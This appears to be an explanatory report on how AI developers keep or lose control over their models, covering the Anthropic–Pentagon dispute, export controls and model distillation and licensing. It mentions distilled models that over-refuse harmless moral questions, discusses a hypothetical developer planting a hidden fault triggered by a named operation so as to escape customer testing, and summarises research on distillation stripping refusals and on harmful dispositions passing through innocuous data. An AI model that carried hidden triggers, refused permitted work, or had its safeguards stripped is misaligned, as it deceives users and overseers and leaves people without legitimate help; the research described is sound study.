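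The exclusion upheld in September lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, before all its active judges instead of a panel of three. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which records no settlement.

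Neither court said the Pentagon had to buy from Anthropic. Even Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

### Does training the next version give a developer power?

The government's technical argument changed as the cases went on. At a March hearing, its lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said it worried that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" instead of merely raising concerns, the Washington Examiner reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. Once the government accepted that Anthropic could not access a deployed copy, this worry could only apply to versions Anthropic had not yet delivered.

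At the D.C. Circuit's hearing on 19 May, Judge Katsas suggested setting aside the question of a real-time kill switch, because the government would still worry that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". The majority accepted this worry in September, writing that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber".

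How much power a developer gains by restricting a new version of its model depends partly on whether the customer can see the restriction. Suppose a ministry runs Heron 5, an older version of a model made by a developer called Larkspur, which does 60 out of 100 kinds of task well. A rival's latest model does 70. Heron 6 could do 80, but Larkspur has trained it to refuse five of them because they involve identifying people in crowds. Heron 6 would still do 75, so the ministry would probably accept it. If Larkspur trained it to refuse fifteen, it would do 65, and the ministry would be better off with the rival's model.

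So Larkspur can make the ministry accept a few refusals, but its lead over the rival and the cost of switching limit how many. Even those refusals may not prevent anything, because the ministry can use Heron 6 for most of its work and the rival's model for the five refused tasks.

Switching to another developer's model can be difficult once a military relies on the one it has. The Washington Examiner reported that Claude helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. Replacing a model in a system like Maven means rewriting software, retesting it and retraining staff, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to do this. The Pentagon can reduce its dependence on any one developer by keeping several suppliers in use, as its May agreements allow.

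A hidden change is harder to deal with. If the ministry tries 3,000 typical prompts on Heron 6 and finds no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one such prompt in a thousand. If it sends a million prompts a month, it could still see almost a thousand failures. The test would also reveal almost nothing about a fault that Larkspur had trained the model to show only when a prompt names a particular operation.

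At a hearing before Judge Lin on 30 July, the government's lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware (Fortune, 2026). Rao had made a similar point in May, calling Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Testing can't rule out a hidden fault, but this is true of every supplier's models, as the government had conceded. The only remaining argument was that Anthropic, unlike its rivals, could not be trusted. Anthropic had a possible motive for sabotage, because it objected to two uses of its models that the department wanted the right to make. But a developer planning sabotage would do better to sign the contract and change the model quietly. By refusing in public, Anthropic gave up its chance to supply the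 next version.

Ordinary unpredictability is easier to manage, because the department can run a new version beside the old one on the same work and keep the old version if the new one is worse. Waiting to upgrade carries risks, especially in a field such as cyber defence, where the other side may be using newer models. Ordinary unpredictability is a good reason to test the next version carefully and have another supplier ready, but a weaker reason to remove a version the department has already tested and used.

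### The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can impose export controls on a developer's models, a power that no private licensee has. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed them on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers until about 1 July.

Only organisations vetted by Anthropic could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for everyone else. According to Masnick (2026), the trigger was a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards), and Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government. Masnick is a critic of the administration, but nothing in his account suggests that Commerce was punishing Anthropic for its position on military use.

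Export controls normally restrict what a company sends abroad. US rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the US as an export, so a company may have to know its users' nationality as well as their location. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, Americans lost access too.

A private licensee that falls out with a developer can stop using the model, but it can't take the model away from the developer's other customers. The government could, because Anthropic hosted the models and could turn them off. A copy running on a customer's disconnected machine would have kept working, although the customer might have broken the law by letting foreign staff use it.

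A developer negotiating with one department has to consider what another department could do to its whole business. Courts can set aside an order meant to punish a company for its speech, but this can take weeks. Anthropic waited 27 days after the president's post for Judge Lin's first injunction. The June shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so at that pace an injunction would have come after it ended.

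### Who should set the limits?

Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, gave the government's case in a public post quoted by thezvi. He wrote that technology embedded in the military must be under the "exclusive control" of elected and appointed leaders, and that a company's terms of use can change and are open to interpretation. He said the dispute wasn't about Anthropic or its particular conditions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

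This is a good argument for not depending on Anthropic. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company, and a commander can't plan an operation around a supplier's interpretation of its own policy. But the argument doesn't justify doing more than refusing to buy. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, called Lewin's principle "entirely defensible" and said the way to enforce it was to cancel the contract and explain why in public. In a brief supporting Anthropic, four technology trade associations led by TechNet (2026) objected to pretextual national-security findings in disputes over commercial terms.

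More than a dozen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including employees of OpenAI and Google, former service secretaries and 149 former judges. The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government. The imbalance suggests that the worry about exclusion extended well beyond Anthropic, though it doesn't show who was right about the statute.

Anthropic's case rests partly on what a developer knows about its own model. In an email to Michael on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not an attempt to second-guess the department's expertise. Anthropic believed Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be.

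The developer's knowledge deserves weight, because Anthropic has seen Claude fail in many settings that the Pentagon's testers might not think to try. But knowing about a risk doesn't settle who may accept it. An engine maker can warn an air force that an engine will fail above a certain temperature and refuse to guarantee it in those conditions, but it doesn't usually forbid the flight. The best reply is that the people a faulty weapon might kill have not accepted the risk, and that nobody has to sell a product for a use they think will kill the wrong people.

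On surveillance, by contrast, Anthropic objected mainly to gaps in the law, which a perfectly reliable model would make easier to exploit. It also feared that Claude might collect too much, which is a concern about reliability. But knowing how Claude works gives Anthropic no special authority on what the law should allow. Its objection to the gaps is one of conscience, which is enough to justify refusing to sell.

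*Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress' Job*, an essay in The UnPopulist, argues that Congress itself should outlaw unconstitutional uses of AI. A statute would meet Lewin's objection, because elected legislators would set the limits. It would also bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, whereas Anthropic could withhold only its own model, and other developers were willing to supply theirs.

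Congress would still have to define "mass surveillance" and "autonomous", which the two sides failed to do in three months of emails. It would also have to ensure that someone could check what happens on classified networks. Congressional committees and inspectors general already have staff with security clearances. If the law required the department to keep its Claude Gov prompts and let those staff read them, they could look for forbidden surveillance. Anthropic could not see those records even while its contract forbade such surveillance.

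## How does distillation turn access to one model into another?

A distiller trains a different model to imitate what the original does on chosen prompts. This doesn't require the original's weights, so a customer who can only send questions and read answers can do it. The method dates from 2015, when Hinton and colleagues used it on image classifiers. Training small open models on the reasoning of leading models has since become a dominant low-cost way to give them specialised abilities, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026).

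Suppose the ministry that licenses Heron from Larkspur wants a small model of its own to sort complaints from the public. It would proceed roughly like this:

1. It chooses prompts, for instance 50,000 old complaints, each with the instruction to name the right department and give a reason.
2. It sends them to Heron and saves the answers.
3. It filters the answers, throwing out those that are wrong, garbled or refusals.
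4. It takes a small open-weight model as the student and adjusts the weights until the student tends to answer as Heron did.
5. It tests the student on complaints it held back from training.

Most of the skill in distillation lies in choosing the prompts and filtering the teacher's answers. The student learns little about subjects the prompts don't cover, and by filtering the answers, the distiller decides which of the teacher's habits to leave out.

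### The mathematics of imitation

A language model generates text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training moves the student's probabilities toward a target, which can be set in two basic ways.

A distiller that has only the teacher's text trains the student to give that text the highest possible probability. If the teacher answered prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training maximises the sum of ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where q is the student's probability for each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. *SODA* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for closed teachers such as GPT-5 or Claude.

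A distiller that can also see the teacher's probabilities, p, can train the student to match all of them. At each position, the distiller minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and the student's probabilities, q. This is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q), and it is zero when the two models agree exactly.

Suppose both models have written "The complaint is" and only three words can follow:

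| Next word | Teacher | Student | Student minus teacher | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.57 |
| sound | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.26 |
| fair | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.17 |

The divergence from teacher to student is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693, or about 0.085 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

The student computes its probabilities from a raw score for each word, called a logit. The slope of the divergence with respect to each logit is the student's probability for that word minus the target probability. *D²-OPD* (2026) uses the same formula. Training moves against the slope, so it raises the logit of "valid" and lowers the other two. If training could change the logits directly, one step of size 1 would give the values in the last column and cut the divergence to about 0.036. But it can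 only change the weights, which also affect the logits at every other position, so it takes many small steps over many examples.

Text alone gives the student the same training signal with more noise. A saved answer contains one word at this position, and two times in ten that word is "sound". Training on one of those answers pushes "sound" up and "valid" down, although the teacher prefers "valid". Over many answers, the pushes average out to the "student minus teacher" column, so a distiller without the probabilities can get the same result but needs more answers.

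### What each kind of access yields

A student model learns least from answers alone. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. It solved 0.76% of the test problems before training and 3.43% after training on questions paired with answers. After training instead on reasoning traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 mini, it solved between 52% and 55%.

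Part of that jump may come from learning the answer format. A model that gets under 1% of school arithmetic right may be failing to set out its answer in the expected form, and the traces would teach it that too. But the gap between the two kinds of training is large because the answer "999,000" gives the student only the result, whereas a trace shows it each multiplication. Apple reportedly gets both from Google. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access* describes Gemini's answers and its chain of thought as training data for smaller models.

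Many developers now hide a model's full reasoning trace or show only a summary. A distiller can partly compensate by having another model invent the missing steps. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) did this with GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed model that shows its answers but not its reasoning. A student trained on Luna's answers plus reconstructed reasoning scored 8.93 points higher on GSM8K than one trained on the same answers alone.

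A distiller with access to token probabilities can use the second objective. It doesn't need the probability of every token, because the few most likely tokens at each position account for most of the probability. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) lists top-ranked tokens and teacher-provided log-probabilities among the usual shortcuts.

Internal activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it works, show both how the teacher represents a prompt and what it writes. Researchers were already training students to match a teacher's middle layers in 2015. In practice, the distiller has to run the teacher on a machine it controls, so this is an option for a licensee with usable weights but hardly ever for an API customer.

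The teacher can also score answers that the student writes itself, which is called on-policy distillation. This gives the student practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which it doesn't get by training only on good answers. If the teacher's probabilities are available, every token gets a score, which *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. In the example above, a student that wrote "valid" would get ln(0.7/0.5), or +0.34, and one that wrote "fair" would get ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.69.

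With text-only access, the distiller can ask the teacher to grade attempts against a list of criteria, as DeepSeek did with Claude according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), or it can train a substitute judge. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Wu and colleagues trained a second model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student for fooling it. Their 14-billion-parameter student became "comparable" to GPT-5-Chat on an automatic test of chat answers. GPT-4o scored the answers, so the result is better evidence of how good they look to a model than of how much the student knows.

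### How much ability passes, and at what cost?

A narrow ability is cheap to copy. The main GSM8K experiments in *The Distillation Game* used 5,238 training questions. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens and the teacher's developer charged $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $52. A small student can also be trained on a single machine. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used one with four gaming graphics cards in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*.

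Broad ability costs far more to distil, because the distiller has to cover every subject it wants the new model to learn. Anthropic says that three Chinese laboratories together collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The laboratories also had to train large models on the results, which requires many advanced chips.

The student's capacity also limits what distillation can achieve, because worked solutions don't help much if the student can't follow the steps. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the small student that had done so well on school arithmetic got 11.25% right after training on questions and answers, and only 12% to 16% after training on the leading models' traces.

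*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation improved performance on most of the tasks tested, and that a much stronger teacher usually helped more. On a few logic tasks, such as spotting formal fallacies, distillation helped little and a stronger teacher gave no consistent advantage.

The trade-offs are clearest in very small students. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) distilled three teachers into students with 0.6 billion parameters. A teacher that reasons before answering scored 88.6 for its summaries, and its student scored 75.1. The student of a larger teacher wrote slightly worse summaries (71.0) but was clearly the best of the three at classifying texts. No single teacher was best at everything, so a distiller with access to several models may do better by using more than one.

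Some of what a student model does well after distillation did not come from the teacher. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traced sentences in distilled models' reasoning to their likely origin. Some came mainly from the teacher, but the student could already produce others, and training had only made them more probable. So when somebody claims that one model "is" a copy of another, much of the apparent copying may be a capable student learning when to use abilities it already had.

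### Do the safeguards pass too?

Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the model they came from. This is certainly true of classifiers, because a distiller sees at most a blocked request, which it will discard when it filters the answers.

Trained refusals are a harder case because they do appear in the teacher's text. If the prompts include requests for nerve agents and the distiller keeps the refusals, the student will learn to refuse. The student won't learn this from prompts that are all about arithmetic, but if it was built on an ordinary open-weight chat model, it starts with the refusals that model's developer trained into it.

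Budathoki and colleagues distilled larger models into three small chat models from the same families (Llama, Gemma and Qwen), using about 15,000 harmless instructions. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the small Llama model complied with 12% of requests before distillation and 40% afterwards. The small Qwen model's rate rose from 18% to 31%. On another collection, the small Gemma model's rate rose from 16% to 51%.

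Distillation is probably only partly to blame. Half of the training signal came from the dataset's own reference answers, and ordinary fine-tuning on those answers, without a teacher, raised the Llama model's rate to 22.5%. This is not surprising, since Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. The format of the training prompts also mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, the Qwen student's rate on HarmBench hardly changed.

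*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports a student model that was even less safe. After training on the answers of Meditron, a medical model, the student gave unsafe replies to 43 of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 23 for the base model it was built from. But Meditron itself gave unsafe replies to 33, so its safeguards were already weak.

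In other tests, distilled models were more cautious. In one privacy test in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models leaked protected information 5% of the time, compared with 22% for ordinary chat models. The distilled models also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, which the chat models almost never refused.

A distiller can transfer a teacher model's safeguards to the student if it wants them. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers steered a teacher until it refused nearly everything, including harmless instructions, then trained a student to learn from it. The student learned the safety behaviour but kept answering harmless requests.

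So Anthropic's claim is a reasonable prediction about a distiller that doesn't care about safeguards, but it is too strong for distillation in general. The student's refusals depend on its starting model, the prompts and what the distiller filters out, none of which the teacher's developer chooses.

### Dispositions that pass through correct answers

A student can pick up a teacher's inclinations even when it doesn't pick up the refusals. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of the model Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that served its task, and another to avoid it. Both versions then answered the same science and knowledge questions. Tang and Yen trained students from other base models on only the correct answers.

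They tested the students in scenarios where a model running an operation must choose between its objective and human safety. A student based on IBM's Granite chose safety 52% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28% after learning from the harm-accepting one, though nothing in the training answers was about safety. The choice of teacher made no consistent difference on tests of whether students refuse harmful requests.

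Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have written different words, mostly ordinary ones such as "how" and "rather". Leaving those tokens out of training shrank the gap between the two Granite students by 59% and the gap for a Qwen student by 29%. Fine-tuning the students on safety examples afterwards made them less careful. Preference training made them more careful, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still chose safety less often than the student of the unmodified model. The effect doesn't depend on the teacher's text, since students that wrote their own answers and received only scores from the teacher also shifted, though by less.

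The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and the Granite student showed almost none. Where the effect does occur, the developer has a faint influence over models it has never seen. This gives it little power, because it can't direct the influence at a particular use and the distiller can at least partly override it through training.

### Traits in lists of numbers

In 2025, a team led by Alex Cloud and Minh Le of Anthropic described "subliminal learning". They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers and asked for its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, according to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, which reported on the version published in *Nature* in April 2026. A copy trained on numbers from a model with no favourite animal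 named the owl 12% of the time.

Worse traits also passed to student models this way. Students trained on numbers generated by a badly behaved teacher model began to encourage crime and violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. This undermines the natural safety check of reading the training data and removing anything objectionable.

The team found the effect mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. One explanation is that two copies of a model share the same accidental connections between unrelated things. If a preference for owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, then training a copy to write those numbers also shifts it towards preferring owls. In a model with different connections, training on the same numbers would change something else. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026)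 made a similar argument that a shared starting point is required.

That requirement now looks too strict. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. But sharing a base helps much more than not sharing one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student named it in a few percent, up from none.

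Abilities transfer in a similar way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model, trained on those answers, became better at counting letters, though it stayed far behind the teacher. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, no better than its control.

Researchers also disagree about how robust these effects are. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their experiments the effect rose and then fell as the add-on got larger, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One Qwen student named the wolf about 50% of the time under the system prompt it had seen in training, but 13% of the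 time without that prompt, not far above its original 9%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, reports that LoRA isn't necessary. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can say whether the owl result depended on LoRA.

Hidden traits in unrelated data are probably a small worry for a distiller whose student comes from a different model family than the teacher. They are a bigger worry for a developer that distils its own large models into smaller ones, or for a licensee that uses a copy of the teacher as the student.

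### Leaving a capability behind

A shared base can also preserve capabilities that the teacher's developer thought it had removed. Developers sometimes train a model to suppress a dangerous capability, a process called unlearning. The suppression tends to be shallow, and a little fine-tuning brings the capability back.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether training a model to act as if it lacks a capability also removes that capability from its weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were practically the same. When they fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean, it relearnt the language quickly, so traces of Korean must have survived in its weights. A model that started with random weights and imitated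 the same English-only model learnt Korean about as slowly as one that had never seen any.

This suggested that unlearning could be made to last by suppressing a capability in the teacher, then distilling the teacher into a student trained from scratch. The student learns from the teacher's outputs and has no old weights that could still hold the suppressed capability. The method worked for removing Korean, and for removing multiplication and division from a model meant to keep only addition and subtraction, although one of the three unlearning methods did less well on arithmetic.

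Starting from random weights takes a lot of computing because the student has to learn everything again. The researchers therefore also tried adding random noise to the suppressed model's weights, then repairing the damage with distillation. More noise made the removal more robust, but the repair required more computing. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% as much computing.

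The language models had only 100 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest models. The method also helps only when the distiller cooperates. A developer could use it to make a safer small model before releasing the weights. But a rival would normally start from a capable open-weight model, which may already have the dangerous knowledge, and leaving that knowledge out of the teacher's answers will not remove it from the rival's model.

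### A separate set of weights

A trained student runs without its teacher, so withdrawing Heron wouldn't stop a student that the ministry had distilled from it. Prompts to the student also bypass Larkspur's classifiers. If Larkspur discovers in May that Heron gives dangerous advice about gas leaks, it can correct Heron, but a student trained in March will keep giving the advice. Larkspur can't tell how many students exist, since the ministry could train one or twenty on the same answers.

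Larkspur still has some control. The student stays about as good as its training made it, so a ministry that wants the next Heron's abilities needs access to that model too. A ministry that uses Heron as a judge needs it until training is finished, and closing the account halfway would leave the student only partly trained. But the ministry would still have every answer it had saved, and it could reuse them next year to train a better base model as the student.

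## What does a developer keep when it licenses distillation?

A developer that sells the right to distil its model can set conditions before the student model exists, including what the student may do, who may have it and for how long. Apple is the best-known buyer of this right. Its phones and computers now run small models that Apple trained partly on the outputs of Google's Gemini.

### What Apple and Google have confirmed

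On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration. In a joint statement published by Google (2026), they said the next generation of Apple's models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". They didn't mention distillation, who would own the resulting models, or what would happen to them when the collaboration ends. Apple declined to comment on the terms, according to a CNBC report quoted by Daring Fireball (2026), a technology blog.

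Apple gave more details in June, when it introduced five new models. Its vice-president of AI, Amar Subramanya, said four of them were trained on proprietary data and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). That is distillation in the ordinary sense, although Subramanya didn't use the word. Two of the four run on Apple's devices and two on its servers. The fifth, AFM Cloud Pro, handles the hardest requests and runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud, in a set-up meant to stop anyone, including Apple, from reading what users send.

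According to Apple's research site, the smallest model has 3 billion parameters, and a larger one for newer devices has 20 billion, of which it uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. Apple called the family "custom-built in collaboration with Google" but did not mention Gemini or distillation. Its list of training sources includes synthetic data (data generated by a model), a category that would cover Gemini's outputs.

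Apple also wrote that all the models shared "a common initial foundation", but did not say who made it. The phone models are students in the usual sense if Apple made that foundation, but if Google made it, they may also contain some of Google's weights, which would give Google a better claim to them.

In Apple's tests, human graders preferred the new main server model on 64.7% of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%. Apple had also changed the model's design and greatly scaled up its training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from Gemini.

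Outsiders can check very little about where the models came from. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) studied the 20-billion-parameter model on a Mac in October, without opening its files, because Apple's licence bars reverse engineering. He could measure only one part of Google's contribution, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Google's open-weight model Gemma 3. This is consistent with distillation, because a student can match a teacher's token probabilities most easily when both use the same tokens. But Apple could have copied the vocabulary without distilling anything.

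### What unnamed sources add

In March 2026 The Information reported that Apple has "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and can use it to produce smaller models. Its source was one person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. Subramanya's statement supports the claim about smaller models, but not the claim about where Gemini runs.

It also isn't clear what "complete access" includes. 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes* says that a student model can learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations, and Apple would normally need to run usable weights for that. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* describes Apple training on Gemini's written answers and reasoning, which it could do with an encrypted copy whose weights it can't read. MacRumors adds that Apple can edit Gemini to change how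 it responds, but Google could also offer this through a fine-tuning service. The reports suggest, but don't establish, that Apple has usable weights.

The deal may not formally be a licence. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Financial Times report that the deal is a cloud-computing contract and a Bloomberg report that its price is $1 billion a year. It also describes a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, modified to run on Apple's servers. That is 400 times as many parameters as Apple's smallest model has. A cloud contract usually provides a service for as long as the customer pays, but this doesn't settle whether Apple may keep its student models after the contract ends.

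### What Google can still stop

Google has almost no practical control over the models on Apple's devices. They run without a connection to Google, so it can't see requests, correct answers or switch the models off. Apple delivers new versions, decides what the models refuse, and does its own safety training and testing. Simon found two small safety models running beside the main one on his Mac. Google's contract may give it a say in these safeguards, but neither company has mentioned this.

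AFM Cloud Pro depends on Google's data centres, so Google could presumably shut the model down, though Google can't read the prompts. Apple's graders found AFM Cloud Pro's text answers only about 10% more satisfying than those of the main server model, which runs on Apple's own chips. Losing AFM Cloud Pro would matter most for long, difficult tasks, but the other four models would keep working.

Google's strongest remaining power is probably its ability to refuse Apple future versions of Gemini. Apple has some protection against this because it continues to develop its own models, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026).

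### Other ways to permit distillation

A developer can keep far more control by selling distillation as a service. In October 2024, OpenAI introduced a service that let customers save answers from a large model and use them to fine-tune a smaller OpenAI model. The smaller model stayed on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could see its traffic, filter its answers and close the account. The customer could still keep the saved answers, and only OpenAI's terms barred the customer from using them to train a competing model elsewhere.

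Amazon announced a similar feature for its cloud service Bedrock that December, but control is divided differently there. Amazon hosts the student, and the customer can't download it. According to Amazon's documentation, though, the companies that supply its models can't see customers' prompts or outputs. If a customer distils one Claude model into a smaller one on Bedrock, Amazon can withdraw the student, but Anthropic has to rely on Amazon to notice misuse.

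Microsoft has much broader rights in OpenAI's technology. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), with "appropriate safety guardrails". An amendment in April 2026 kept the 2032 date but made the licence non-exclusive. The October terms also set computing thresholds for any AGI that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's intellectual property before AGI is declared. The companies didn't say in their announcement whether Microsoft may distil the models, or whether it may keep derived models after 2032.

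Developers of open-weight models grant permission to everyone at once, and their terms vary widely:

- DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, expressly allows people to distil its R1 model.
- Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbade using its outputs to improve other large language models. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta has allowed this, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name.
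- Google's terms for Gemma 3 treat a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma as a derivative. Whoever distributes it must pass on Google's use restrictions, and must delete it if Google ends the agreement over a breach. Google dropped these conditions for Gemma 4, which it released under the permissive Apache licence.
- Moonshot, another Chinese developer, requires very large commercial products built on its model Kimi K2.5 or derivative works to display the model's name. The threshold is 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

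US companies use these permissions too. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its model Inkling, according to the South China Morning Post, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Moonshot's licence doesn't specify whether a model trained only on Kimi's outputs is a derivative work. Even if it is, Moonshot could require little more than a label in a successful product, and couldn't restrict what people do with Inkling.

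### The clauses that decide control

The most useful clause for a developer states the permitted purpose. OpenAI's business terms have let customers train models on its outputs to sort or classify data, but not distribute those models. Apple also limited the purpose of adapters, small add-ons that fine-tune its on-device model. Its October developer agreement (Apple, 2025) defined an adapter as one made "for a purpose permitted by" its acceptable-use requirements, so an adapter made for any other purpose falls outside the definition. Apple has since revised the agreement, and Simon reports that the company no longer offers adapters to outside developers.

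The parties also have to decide who owns the student model. A licensee that supplies its own data and computers will want to own it. If the licensee owns the student, the developer has only the licensee's promises about it. If the developer owns the student, it may also have a claim against anyone who later holds the model, although the law on who can own a model's weights is unsettled.

Limits on size and devices are easier to check than limits on purpose. A size limit keeps a student model from becoming a full rival to its teacher. A device limit makes some misuse visible, because a model licensed only for phones shouldn't be running on a server. But neither limit controls what the student does, and as small models improve, a limit that looks strict when the license is signed may allow a much more capable student a few years later.

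A ban on further distillation forbids the licensee from training an unrestricted second model on the first student's answers. Apple has a rule for its own models that would probably prohibit this. An app developer quotes it in *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a question on Apple's forum. Users agree not to access the models by program "except as expressly permitted". Collecting 50,000 answers by hand would be impractical, so the rule could stop most distillers who obey it. It could also restrict ordinary software, and the developer was asking whether it applied to his app.

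The developer may also want to test a student model before release, since distillation can weaken refusals. A test covers only the version submitted, so the license has to require a new test after any fine-tuning. It also has to specify what happens if the student fails, because otherwise the licensee can ignore the result.

Inherited usage policies are meant to apply to people who never dealt with the original developer. Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reproduces a version that Apple has used, which requires app developers to follow Apple's acceptable-use requirements and "maintain reasonable guardrails" that support them. A company can pass its own rules down to thousands of others this way, but there is no public evidence that Google requires Apple to do so. Any such rules from Google would apply to app developers only through Apple's agreement, and Apple would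 have to enforce them.

An audit clause lets the developer check these promises. It should cover the licensee's list of students, records of who received them, and the systems where they run. Apple lets outside researchers verify that nobody stores or reads users' data in its private cloud. That same privacy protection would keep an auditor working for Google from reading the prompts to find out what the students are used for.

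Finally, the licence has to say what happens to the student when the licence ends. The licensee could delete the student, keep using it without improving it, or keep it for good. A phone maker would resist deletion, because it can't easily remove a model from millions of phones already sold. Apple would probably have insisted on keeping its students for at least the life of the devices, though neither company has said so.

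### A phone assistant changes hands

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer of Heron, licenses distillation to a phone maker called Tansy. Tansy may make student models of up to 4 billion parameters, which it will own but may use only as assistants on its own phones. It makes a 3-billion-parameter student called Wren, which passes Larkspur's safety test.

Three years later, without asking Larkspur, Tansy sells its assistant business, including Wren's weights, to a data-analysis company called Corvane. Corvane fine-tunes Wren to read intercepted messages and rank the senders by how likely they are to organise a strike. It then sells the service to a police force.

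| Term in Tansy's licence | Does it reach the new use? | Who could notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Only as a phone assistant | Yes, if Corvane is bound by the licence | Corvane's staff and the police |
| No more than 4 billion parameters | No, Wren is the same size | Nobody, as there is no breach |
| Only on Tansy's phones | Yes, if Corvane is bound | Anyone who learns that Wren runs on a server |
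| No training of other models on Wren's outputs | No, Corvane fine-tuned Wren itself | Nobody, as there is no breach |
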